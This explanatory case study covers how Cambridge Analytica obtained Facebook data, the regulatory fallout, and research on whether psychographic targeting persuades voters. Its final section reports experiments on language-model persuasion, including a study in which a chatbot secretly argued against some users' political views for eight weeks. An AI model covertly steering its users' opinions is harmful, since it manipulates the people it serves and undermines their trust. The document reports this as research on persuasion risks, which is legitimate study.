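# The Cambridge Analytica scandal and the 2018 US congressional hearings: a case study in tech-industry accountability

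## What happened, and what rules covered Facebook in 2018?

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, when British and American newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected it but had a friend who did. Congress questioned Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April, and Cambridge Analytica closed in May. Agencies and courts later imposed the largest penalties on Facebook under laws that predated the scandal. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The case is therefore useful for examining whether public pressure on a technology firm leads to binding rules.

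### The people and the firms

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, ran the world's largest social network and made nearly all its money from advertising aimed at its users. It had more than 2.3 billion monthly users and 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, according to a complaint later filed against it by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2019). Facebook also let outside developers build apps for its service, and until April 2015 many of those apps could collect data about the friends of people who installed them.

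Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiling to political campaigns. It was an offshoot of SCL Group, a British political and military contractor, and dates from December 2013, according to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 ruling on the firm by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. Accounts of who founded it differ. Quartz's *The Cambridge Analytica scandal is wildly confusing. This timeline will help* credits SCL, while Davies (2018), in *Facebook Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, names Robert Mercer, a wealthy Republican donor. The New York Times had company documents that more or less reconcile the two. Its investigation, also published in Australia as The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), describes a joint venture in which Mercer put in $15 million and owned almost all of a new American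 company, while SCL's London staff serviced its contracts. Alexander Nix, a British salesman, ran both operations. Stephen Bannon, later an adviser to Donald Trump, sat on the board and chose the name.

Cambridge Analytica's selling point was psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording a message to suit the recipient's inferred personality. This required personality data on a national scale, which the company did not have.

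Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, supplied the data. In May 2014 he set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), to do the work separately from his university post. GSR's app was a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". Facebook and Kogan have never agreed about what he told people the app was for. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Facebook's deputy general counsel, Grewal (2018), wrote that Kogan "lied to us" and broke the rules by passing the data on. In an email that Davies quotes, Kogan wrote that his terms had plainly covered selling and licensing the data.

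The whistleblower was Christopher Wylie, a Canadian in his mid-twenties who helped build Cambridge Analytica, brought Kogan in and left in 2014. "We exploited Facebook to harvest millions of people's profiles," he told The Observer, as quoted in DW's *Facebook data scandal* (2018). He admitted to the Times that his team had not really asked where the data came from, and Facebook listed his own later company among the recipients. Cambridge Analytica said he had left to start a rival and wanted to hurt the firm. The Times also had company emails, spoke to half a dozen former employees and contractors, and looked at some of the raw data itself, so the story did not rest on his word alone.

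### From the quiz to the hearings

- Summer 2014: A survey firm recruited about 270,000 Facebook users to take the quiz, and Kogan's app collected data on them and on their friends. Cambridge Analytica worked on that autumn's congressional elections. Kogan went on transferring data to the firm until May 2015.
- December 11, 2015: The Guardian, The Observer's sister paper, reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data for Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Within days, the SEC alleged, both Kogan and the firm privately confirmed the transfer to Facebook. Facebook told them to delete what they had and did not tell the public what it had found.
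- 2016: Cambridge Analytica worked for Cruz and then for Trump. It later denied having used Kogan's data in that election.
- March 16 and 17, 2018: After a week of questions from the Times, Facebook announced that it was suspending SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie. The Times and The Observer published the next day. Channel 4 News in Britain had also filmed Nix undercover, boasting of dirty tricks, and the firm suspended him within days.
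- March 20, 2018: The FTC began looking into whether Facebook had broken an earlier privacy settlement, according to the timeline by Yadav (2019), in *Cambridge Analytica data scandal*.
- April 4, 2018: Facebook raised the number of people affected from the roughly 50 million in the first reports to as many as 87 million, as Segarra (2018), in *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, reported.
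- April 10 and 11, 2018: Zuckerberg testified in Congress. More hearings followed that year, and Wylie appeared in May.
- May 2, 2018: Cambridge Analytica and SCL's elections business stopped work and began insolvency proceedings.

The figure of 87 million is a maximum. Facebook conceded that it did not know exactly how many people the app had affected. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes this caveat and puts about 70.5 million of the 87 million in the United States.

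In its closing statement, Cambridge Analytica (2018) described its methods as legal and standard in online advertising, cited a barrister it had hired who found the allegations not "borne out by the facts", and blamed a "siege of media coverage" for driving away its customers. The FTC disagreed in 2019 and held that the firm had deceived the people who took the quiz. That ruling carries less weight than a contested one would, because the bankrupt company never filed an answer and the commissioners accepted the facts as their own staff had alleged them.

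### The law in March 2018

No federal statute set general limits on what a private company could do with personal data. Congress had legislated sector by sector, with one law for banks, another for health care, and another for data about children online. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law*, a 2019 briefing for members of Congress, uses the common term "patchwork" for the result. These laws mostly did not cover what adults liked on a social network or who their friends were. Older statutes on wiretapping and hacking let individuals sue, but they deal with interception and unauthorized access, and Facebook had given Kogan's app access. The Constitution's privacy protections did not apply either, because they restrain only the government.

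That left the FTC, which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC had brought hundreds of privacy and data-security cases on these two grounds and settled most of them. The best-established principle from these cases was that a company must keep its own privacy promises, so a case tended to start from what the company had told its users. If the company had been candid, the FTC had a much harder time challenging how much data it gathered or how widely it shared the data.

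The FTC also had limited powers, despite the number of cases it had brought. For a first violation of Section 5, it could ask a court for an injunction or make a company give up its gains, but it could not seek a civil penalty. It could seek penalties only when a company broke an existing order or a formal FTC rule. It had never written such a rule on data protection because Congress required a cumbersome procedure for rules of that kind. Users could not sue under the Act themselves because it contains no private right of action.

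By 2018, however, Facebook was already under a consent order, which is a settlement with an agency that binds a company's future conduct, with penalties for breach. Facebook had agreed to the order in November 2011 to settle an eight-count FTC complaint. The complaint alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The allegations included that Facebook had retroactively changed users' privacy in December 2009 without their consent and had made misleading claims about what outside apps could see. Facebook paid no penalty and admitted no violation in the settlement.

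The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), issued that July, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it protected users' information, including how much control users had, what it made available to third parties, and what steps it took to check those parties' safeguards. Before sharing information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded a user's privacy settings, Facebook had to tell the user in a notice separate from its privacy policy and get their express consent. When someone deleted information or closed an account, Facebook had to cut off third parties' access to the data on its servers within 30 days, with a few exceptions. It also had to run a written privacy programme that identified foreseeable risks and tested the safeguards against them. For twenty years, it had to hire an independent, FTC-approved assessor to certify every two years that the programme worked. The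 order was to last until July 2032 at the earliest.

Under an exception in the order that bears directly on Kogan's app, Facebook did not need a user's express consent if another user who already had access to the information initiated the sharing, and the sharing stayed within the first user's privacy settings. That comes close to describing friend permissions, the setting that let an app collect data about an installer's friends, and Grewal was careful to write that the app had reached only friends whose settings allowed it. Facebook therefore had an argument on consent, but it was more exposed on misrepresentation, because those settings may not have given people the control Facebook said they had. The FTC later charged Facebook with breaching the order by deceiving users about their control, in a case it settled in 2019 for $5 billion.

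The FTC relied a good deal on written assessments to supervise Facebook under the order. Facebook sent the agency the first assessment but could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. A public commenter on the draft order wanted random, unannounced audits. In its *Letters to Commenters* (2012), the FTC replied that the scheduled assessments and its own monitoring would be enough. It added that each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000 a day, which it hoped would deter the company. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented. According to the FTC, he doubted that a settlement in which Facebook expressly denied liability served the public interest, and he worried that the order might not clearly cover every representation made on Facebook.

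According to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. EPIC is a privacy campaign group that had pressed for stricter terms, so it is not a neutral observer, but the dates support its account. Kogan collected his data two years into the order, The Guardian reported on it in 2015, and the inquiry that led to charges began only after the news stories of March 2018.

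Many states had their own consumer-protection statutes, known as "little FTC Acts," that also forbade unfair or deceptive practices, and state officials could enforce them without federal action. Nearly every state also had a data-breach law that imposed duties or liability on companies whose security failed. That may help explain why Facebook objected so strongly to the word "breach." Grewal called the claim of a "data breach" completely false, saying that nobody had hacked a system or stolen a password. Britain, unlike the United States, had a general data-protection law, and its information commissioner opened her own inquiry.

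### What "accountability" can mean

People who argue over whether anyone held Facebook to account often mean different things by accountability. A company may have to explain itself to people with the authority to question it. It may have to pay a fine, a settlement or damages. Or it may have to change its conduct under a binding rule, meaning one that someone can enforce and that carries a penalty for breaking it.

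A company can have to explain itself, pay a penalty or take on new duties without facing the other two. The 2012 order placed new duties on Facebook but imposed no fine. A congressional hearing can produce explanations, but does not by itself impose a payment or a duty. A company can also pay a large fine and carry on as before if the fine comes with no conditions. Cambridge Analytica's end does not fit any of the three very well, because its customers deserted it and it had been out of business for more than a year when the FTC ruled against it.

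In the spring of 2018, Facebook promised to restrict what developers could collect, though no law required it to. A public promise about privacy has some legal force in the United States, because a company that misdescribes its own practices violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. But the company can still choose to promise less in future, a freedom it would not have under a binding rule.

A consent order applies only to the company that signed it, so Facebook's did not require other firms to hire an assessor or ask for express consent. Those firms could still study it for hints about what the FTC would consider deceptive, and the Congressional Research Service noted that some scholars treat the agency's settlements as a "common law of privacy". Imposing the same duties on the whole industry would have required a statute or a formal FTC rule, and neither existed in March 2018.

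## How did the data of up to 87 million people reach Cambridge Analytica?

Most of those people's data probably did not reach Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's software may have given Kogan's quiz app data on as many as 87 million people worldwide, but Kogan sold roughly 30 million profiles, the number investigators traced from him to Cambridge Analytica. All of the traced profiles were American.

Three American complaints from July 2019 describe how the data reached Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) is the case against the consultancy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accuses Facebook of breaking its consent order, and the SEC's complaint concerns what Facebook had told investors. Facebook, Kogan and Nix all settled, so no trial tested the allegations. Britain's data-protection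 regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had better access to the consultancy's computers because its staff searched the firm's offices under a warrant in March 2018. The ICO reported its findings in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) and in a closing letter to Parliament (2020).

### An app old enough to see friends

Cambridge Analytica's interest in Facebook data began with research at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. Academics there had found that they could predict a person's scores on five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or OCEAN) from the public Facebook pages the person had "liked". The FTC gives the example that liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could go with a conservative and conventional personality.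 The academics claimed that as few as 68 likes were enough to predict a range of characteristics accurately. This appealed to a political firm because the likes were already on Facebook, so it wouldn't need to persuade each person to take a personality test.

The firm first approached David Stillwell, an academic at the centre whose "myPersonality" quiz had gathered a large Facebook dataset for research. Witnesses told the ICO that he turned the firm down on data-protection grounds. Kogan, who had been part of the same discussions, offered to do the work with his own app.

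Kogan's app was valuable mostly because of its age. Outside apps requested data from Facebook through an interface called the Graph API. The first version, from 2010, returned data about both the person who installed an app and that person's friends. On April 30, 2014, Facebook announced a second version that would return data only about the installer. New apps had to use the second version immediately, but existing apps could stay on the first for another year. Cambridge Analytica had no existing app, and one it built that May could not have collected friends' data. Kogan had created his in November 2013 for his university research.

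On May 6, 2014, Kogan asked Facebook for extended access that would last beyond May 2015. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it left the app connected, according to the ICO. On June 4, Kogan's company GSR signed a contract with SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica.

### What the quiz-takers agreed to

Kogan renamed the app and rewrote its terms, with some help from Wylie. Qualtrics, a survey company based in Utah, then recruited Americans in four waves over the summer of 2014 and paid those who finished the quiz and connected their Facebook accounts. The payment was a few dollars according to the FTC and less than a dollar according to the ICO. Cambridge Analytica and SCL covered the costs of running the app and analysing the results, which came to more than $500,000, or roughly two cents for each of 30 million profiles. They also added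 questions about national security because one client was interested in the subject.

At first, half of the participants refused to let the app have their Facebook data. Kogan, Nix and the firm then added a false assurance to the request: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app took each person's Facebook User ID, a permanent identifier that links to their profile, along with their gender, birth date, current city, list of friends and page likes. The ICO lists more data that people who installed the app could share, depending on their settings, including timeline posts, email addresses and messages.

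The FTC based its main deception charge on that one sentence and did not need to prove anything about the friends. In the ruling that followed, it held that a false express claim about privacy is material, meaning it matters to consumers' choices. The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* identifies this as one of the ruling's two notable features.

Facebook sent the app data about installers' friends because the installers had agreed, without asking the friends themselves. These friend permissions covered about thirty kinds of information, including work history, relationships, photos, and religious and political views. Kogan's app took only the friends' names, User IDs, genders, birth dates, current cities and page likes.

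In principle, a friend could have prevented this by changing a Facebook setting called "Apps others use", which controlled what other people's apps could collect. By default, it shared everything except religious and political views and the "Interested in" field, and very few users ever changed the default. The setting was at the bottom of a page about apps, which someone who used no apps had little reason to open. On the main privacy page, people could restrict their posts to "Friends", but there was no notice that their friends' apps could read those posts too. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had removed a warning about this from that page about four months after the 2012 consent order took effect.

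Facebook's lawyer Grewal was therefore right when he wrote that the app had collected information only about friends whose settings allowed it. But this is a weak defence, because nearly everyone's settings allowed it by default.

### From page likes to voter records

Kogan had both quiz answers and page likes for the people who installed the app. He used them to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, then ran it on their friends, who had never taken the quiz. He generally required at least ten likes to be confident in a score. People still dispute how accurate the scores were and whether they changed anyone's vote.

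Campaigns work from lists of registered voters, so a personality score attached only to a Facebook account is of little use to them. SCL therefore sent GSR its voter records, and the two matched these to Facebook accounts by name, date of birth and location. They tested the matching on a small sample before paying for the full recruitment, since the project would have had little value without it. GSR then put the results in a secure online "drop-zone", and Cambridge Analytica collected what it wanted from there. A finished record could combine a voter's ID, name and address with predicted personality traits, a likely party preference, and estimates of how often and how consistently the person voted.

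The deliveries grew over the following year. Under the June 2014 contract, which covered 11 states, GSR kept the original data and licensed the scores. The first batches, delivered that autumn, covered about 2.1 million voters. A second agreement, signed in January 2015 and worth £200,000 to GSR, added the other 39 states. This time, according to the SEC, Cambridge Analytica also got much of the underlying data, including names, birthdays, locations and an agreed number of page likes.

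Under an April 2015 addendum, Kogan gave the firm the data he had used to train his algorithm, along with data showing which people had liked any of about 500 pages chosen by SCL. He completed the transfers by the end of May. The ICO later found evidence that in September 2015 the firm held data including 570 data points on Facebook likes for each of 30 million people. It also found that SCL had discussed repeating the survey itself so that it could build its own models without Kogan.

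The ICO found that Kogan or GSR had also shared some of the data with Eunoia Technologies (Wylie's later company) and with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. The SEC described a separate deal in autumn 2014 that gave an unnamed company all the page likes of about 30 million Americans.

### What the software allowed and the policy forbade

Facebook's systems worked as designed up to the point where the data reached GSR, and Kogan did not have to bypass any technical control.

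Kogan did break Facebook's Platform Policy, which developers accepted by ticking a box. Since at least 2012, it had prohibited them from selling user data or transferring it to anyone who intended to profit from it. The SEC treated both rounds of deliveries to Cambridge Analytica as violations, even though in the first Kogan passed on scores he had derived from the data.

The collection itself was also questionable under Facebook's policy. Apps were supposed to request only the data they needed to run or to improve the user's experience, and there is no obvious need for a personality quiz to collect what the quiz-taker's friends like. The ICO read the policy as excluding commercial uses altogether. But the Graph API could not detect why a developer wanted data, and Facebook generally did not ask before granting access. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy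 policy, but nobody at Facebook reviewed the policy itself. Kogan has maintained that his terms plainly covered selling the data. If so, they contradicted Facebook's rules, and Facebook had no process that would have caught the conflict.

This is why people disagree about the word "breach". On March 17, 2018, a Guardian headline called the episode a "Major Data Breach". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) lists the headline among the documents in a shareholder lawsuit against Facebook. Facebook objected that nobody had broken in, which is a fair objection if "breach" has its ordinary security meaning.

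The ICO used "breach" in a different sense, to mean a failure to meet a legal duty. British law required organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it secure, and the regulator found that Facebook had failed to do either. It had let developers take data without clear enough consent, including from people who were only friends of an app's users, and it had not made suitable checks on the apps and developers using its platform. In this sense, a company can breach its duty of security even if nobody breaks into its systems. The ICO's usage seems more informative here because it covers Facebook's part in the episode as well as Kogan's, but it depends on a legal duty that had no general equivalent in American federal law.

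### How many people?

The 270,000 installers were about 0.3% of the 87 million people, or one for roughly every 320 others. If these figures are right, the average installer probably had more than 320 friends, because Facebook counted each account once even if several of its friends had taken the quiz.

The number of installers is uncertain. The ICO put it at up to about 320,000 in 2018 and at some 300,000 worldwide in 2020, which would lower the number of people affected per installer to about 270 or 290. Facebook gave the ICO two counts of British people who used the app, 1,040 and 1,765, and estimated that the app had collected data on at least a million people in Britain. Even the higher count implies more than 560 people for every British user. The most likely explanation is that many of the million were friends of people who took the quiz in other countries, mainly the United States.

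The figure of 87 million comes from Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), who wrote near the end of *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* that the information of "up to 87 million people" might have been "improperly shared with Cambridge Analytica". In a note on its method, which TechRadar quotes, Facebook said it had used "as expansive a methodology as possible" to estimate the maximum number of separate accounts that either installed the app or might have had their data shared with it by a friend. Facebook did not know precisely what the app had passed on.

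The estimate therefore overstates how many people's data Cambridge Analytica received. Facebook counted everyone the app might have reached, and Schroepfer then described all of them as people whose information might have gone to the consultancy.

Facebook itself relied on the distinction between the data Kogan collected and the data he shared with Cambridge Analytica when it appealed against a British fine later in 2018. Research Live's *Facebook to appeal against £500,000 ICO fine* reports Facebook's argument that the ICO had found no evidence of Kogan sharing British users' data with Cambridge Analytica. The ICO later confirmed that the data he shared related to registered voters in the United States, although the 87 million includes at least a million British users.

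The published figures measure different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 million | First news reports, March 2018 | Profiles that Kogan's app harvested |
| Up to 87 million | Facebook, April 2018 | The most accounts worldwide that the app could have reached |
| 50–65 million, plus 250,000–270,000 installers | FTC, July 2019 | Friends whose data the app harvested, plus installers in the United States |
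| About 30 million | SEC, July 2019; ICO, October 2020 | Americans whose data Kogan passed to Cambridge Analytica |

The journalists who first reported 50 million did not have Facebook's records of who was friends with whom. The FTC did not explain how it calculated its range of 50–65 million, which implies about 185 to 260 friends per installer. It said the range included at least 30 million identifiable American consumers, which is consistent with other investigators' count of the people in the transferred files. Thirty million is the best figure for how many people's data Cambridge Analytica obtained. The 87 million figure is more useful as a measure of how many people's data friend permissions exposed.

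### The end of friend permissions, and the exceptions

Facebook already knew that friend permissions were a problem. By August 2013 it had decided to end them, and it explained why in an internal document: "Users should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. The next month, Facebook audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," one employee wrote. In 2014, senior managers saw reports that more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day.

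At its developer conference in April 2014, Facebook presented the change as a matter of trust, telling the audience that "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves." According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook told developers that existing apps had another year, but did not tell users.

Kogan's work for Cambridge Analytica took place almost entirely within that one-year grace period. He signed the contract five weeks after the announcement and recruited his quiz-takers that summer. If Facebook had cut off existing apps at once, he could not have collected data on the quiz-takers' friends. Facebook had an ordinary commercial reason for the delay, since developers needed time to rewrite their code and adjust businesses that relied on the data. But that does not explain why it let users believe the change had already happened.

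When the year ended on April 30, 2015, Facebook privately let more than two dozen companies keep their access. These companies, which the Justice Department called "Whitelisted Developers", included gaming, retail and technology firms and makers of dating apps. Some kept it for months and others for years, and a few that had received it for a beta test still had it in June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified.

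Money had also affected which developers kept access to user data. At one point in 2013, Facebook considered asking developers that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed the data, while cutting off those that spent less.

These exceptions do not explain how Cambridge Analytica got its data. Facebook had refused Kogan's request for more time, and he had finished collecting data before most of the exceptions mattered. But the exceptions made Facebook's public statements about friend permissions untrue for three more years, and the government charged them as a separate violation of the consent order.

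### What Facebook did after December 2015

The Guardian put its allegations to Facebook before publishing them on December 11, 2015. Facebook replied that it was "carefully investigating" and would take "swift action" against anyone who had misused people's information, which could include banning companies and making them destroy data. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica from the platform in March 2018, 27 months after the article appeared.

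Kogan and the firm confirmed the transfer that month but admitted to sharing only personality scores. The Facebook employee dealing with them, who administered the Platform Policy, concluded that sharing even the scores broke the policy. The employee told both to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica later replied that it had deleted what it received.

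In June 2016, Facebook signed a settlement with Kogan, who certified that he had deleted his data. He also disclosed that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and some page likes as well as scores, so the account he and the firm had given in December was incomplete. Facebook did not obtain a matching certificate from Cambridge Analytica until April 2017, five months after the presidential election. Nix signed that certificate, which stated that the firm had "permanently deleted and destroyed" all the data.

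Facebook relied on these assurances. The SEC described demands and signed statements over those sixteen months, but no inspection of anyone's computers. As a private company, Facebook could not get a search warrant, but it had some leverage to ask for an outside audit because it was negotiating a settlement with Kogan and selling advertising to Cambridge Analytica.

An inspection would probably have found some of the data. The ICO established from internal emails and interviews with former staff that the firm had searched its servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what it found. Around the time Nix signed the certificate, employees ran scripts that deleted more of the data from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import". So the firm's first assurance was wrong, and the firm still held some of the data during the 2016 election. Employees also told the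 ICO that some of the models the firm had built from the data might have survived every round of deletion. The FTC addressed this in its 2019 settlements with Kogan and Nix, which required them to destroy the data and any work product derived from it.

In September 2015, before The Guardian's article, employees in Facebook's political advertising group had already asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica was "scraping" user data (collecting it automatically without permission). One called the firm "sketchy (to say the least)". From August to November 2016, some of the same team knew that the firm was naming advertising audiences after personality traits for certain clients. This gave Facebook good reason to check a claim that the data had been deleted, although it did not prove that the firm was using Kogan's data.

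More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups, learned that Kogan's transfer had broken the policy, but Facebook did not tell the public. When reporters asked about the investigation in February 2017, its communications staff pointed them to Cambridge Analytica's own statement that it did not use Facebook data. The next month, they told reporters that the investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing", although Facebook had identified a violation more than a year earlier. In nine quarterly and annual reports to investors, Facebook described the misuse of data by developers as something that might happen. The SEC blamed this partly on poor procedures, because the staff who tracked policy violations never saw the draft reports.

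Facebook also had no organised way of tracking the data it had released to developers, which later hampered its audit of other apps. "It's clear now that we didn't do enough," Zuckerberg told reporters on the day Facebook published the figure of 87 million, according to KQED's *Facebook says Cambridge Analytica data grab may be much bigger than first*. On April 9, 2018, almost 28 months after The Guardian's article, Facebook began telling users whether Cambridge Analytica might have received their information.

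## Did psychological profiling change how people voted?

Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles swayed an election, and any effect on votes in 2016 was probably small. Nix told clients that the profiles could change how people voted. For that to be true, Facebook likes would have to reveal personality, messages tailored to personality would have to persuade better than ordinary ones, and the firm would have to make both work in a real campaign. Researchers have good evidence that likes reveal something about personality and mixed evidence that tailored messages persuade better, but there is little evidence that Cambridge Analytica did this successfully in 2016.

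### What likes reveal

The best-known study came from the Cambridge centre whose work had first interested the firm. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed likes that 58,466 American volunteers had shared through the myPersonality app. Most of the volunteers had also taken a personality test. The researchers built a table showing which of 55,814 things each person had liked, then condensed it into 100 summary scores per person that captured which likes tended to go together. They trained a model to predict each trait from these scores and measured its accuracy on people left out of the training.

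Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting personality. The correlation between predicted scores and test scores (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. If scores follow a bell curve, a prediction with a correlation of 0.4 puts a person on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the personality test was itself imprecise. When people took it twice, their two openness scores had a correlation of only 0.50, so Facebook likes were nearly as informative as the test for that trait.

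The median person in Kosinski and colleagues' sample had 68 likes. The paper found no threshold at 68. Even one like helped a little in profiling someone, and each further like added less. The claim that 68 likes are enough to profile someone, which the FTC repeated in its complaint, seems to come from this paper.

Two of the same researchers then compared computer predictions with human judgments in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which used 86,220 volunteers and a longer questionnaire. Predictions from likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed ten likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to do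 better than a spouse. Ten likes was also Kogan's usual minimum, so his model may have been about as accurate as a colleague for some voters.

These results don't transfer directly to Cambridge Analytica, because Kogan built his own models on his own data. The volunteers in the 2013 study were also young, averaging about 26. That study's model was best at predicting characteristics such as party, sex and ethnicity, which American campaigns can often get from voter files and commercial data.

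### Do matched messages persuade better?

A campaign gains from knowing someone's personality only if it can use that knowledge to write a more persuasive message. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), using three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers inferred it from single likes. For example, they treated people who liked "Stargate" as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

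In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some ads for extraverted women and others for introverted women, and showed both kinds to both groups. They did the same for a crossword app, with ads for people high and low in openness. For a puzzle game whose players tended to be introverted, they compared the company's usual ad, with the phrase "intense action", to a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

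| Product | Comparison | People reached | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Ads that matched or mismatched extraversion | 3.1 million | 15 matched, 10 mismatched |
| Crossword app | Ads that matched or mismatched openness | 84,000 | 661 matched, 507 mismatched |
| Puzzle game | Tailored ad or the company's usual ad | 534,000 | 374 tailored, 324 usual |

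The often-repeated figure of "up to 50% more purchases" comes from the beauty retailer's campaign. It amounts to about five extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached, and matching made no difference to how many clicked. The comparison also favors tailoring, because it was against ads written for the wrong personality, while a company without personality data would presumably run an ordinary ad. Only the puzzle-game campaign compared tailoring with an ad the company already used, and tailoring increased installs by about 15%.

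Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected to the study by Matz and colleagues in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). In a proper experiment, chance decides who sees which message. Matz and colleagues chose the audience, but Facebook's software chose which members saw each ad, favouring people it predicted would respond. Two ads aimed at the same group could therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales might come from the people rather than the wording. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results.

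The crossword campaign gives some reason to take the objection seriously. Among people low in openness, the group mainly responsible for the difference in installs, the matched ad reached about 18,200 people and the mismatched ad about 8,900. This imbalance doesn't prove that the two ads reached different types of people, but it is consistent with the software choosing who saw each ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024) later found in an experiment that platforms' testing tools deliver different ads to different mixes of users, even during a test that is supposed to compare the ads.

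Voting also differs from buying make-up or installing a game because most voters in an American general election already have a party and hear from both sides for months. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts within two months of a general election, an effect they called "substantively zero". They thought the earlier studies could support a figure of one in 175 at most.

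Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade people earlier in the year, but in the few studies that checked again later, the effect had faded. Campaigns had clearer effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. It is therefore more plausible that Cambridge Analytica helped Cruz in the 2016 primaries than that it helped Trump that November. But Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on online advertising, and none of their experiments tested messages matched to personality. They also found that campaigns could sometimes locate persuadable voters, but only by running large experiments during the same election and seeing who responded, not just by buying more data about people.

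### What newer experiments found

Language models have since removed one practical obstacle to psychographic targeting, the cost of writing a different message for each kind of person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike shoes, fitted to the personalities of 297 people. The results favoured personalisation, but the ads were again for consumer products.

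*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political ads matched to their openness as more persuasive than unmatched ads. A 2025 follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reports that the advantage persisted when people were warned. This research is the closest modern test of what Nix was selling, and it gives his claims some support. But participants were rating ads, and someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their vote. The researchers also measured openness with a questionnaire, whereas a campaign guessing it from likes would often show people the wrong ad.

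Other experiments measured political opinions directly and found less benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people using information about each of them. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive overall than the untailored ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger set of experiments with 19 language models, found that personalisation mattered less than how developers had trained and prompted the model.

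Language models can be persuasive without psychological profiling. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven models changed people's political attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. But survey participants have agreed to pay attention, and a real campaign can't count on voters to do that.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot's hidden persuasion changes people's political views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation.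 Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. When opinions are treated as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign moved it by one, too little to distinguish from zero. The main difficulty was getting basic income into the conversation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

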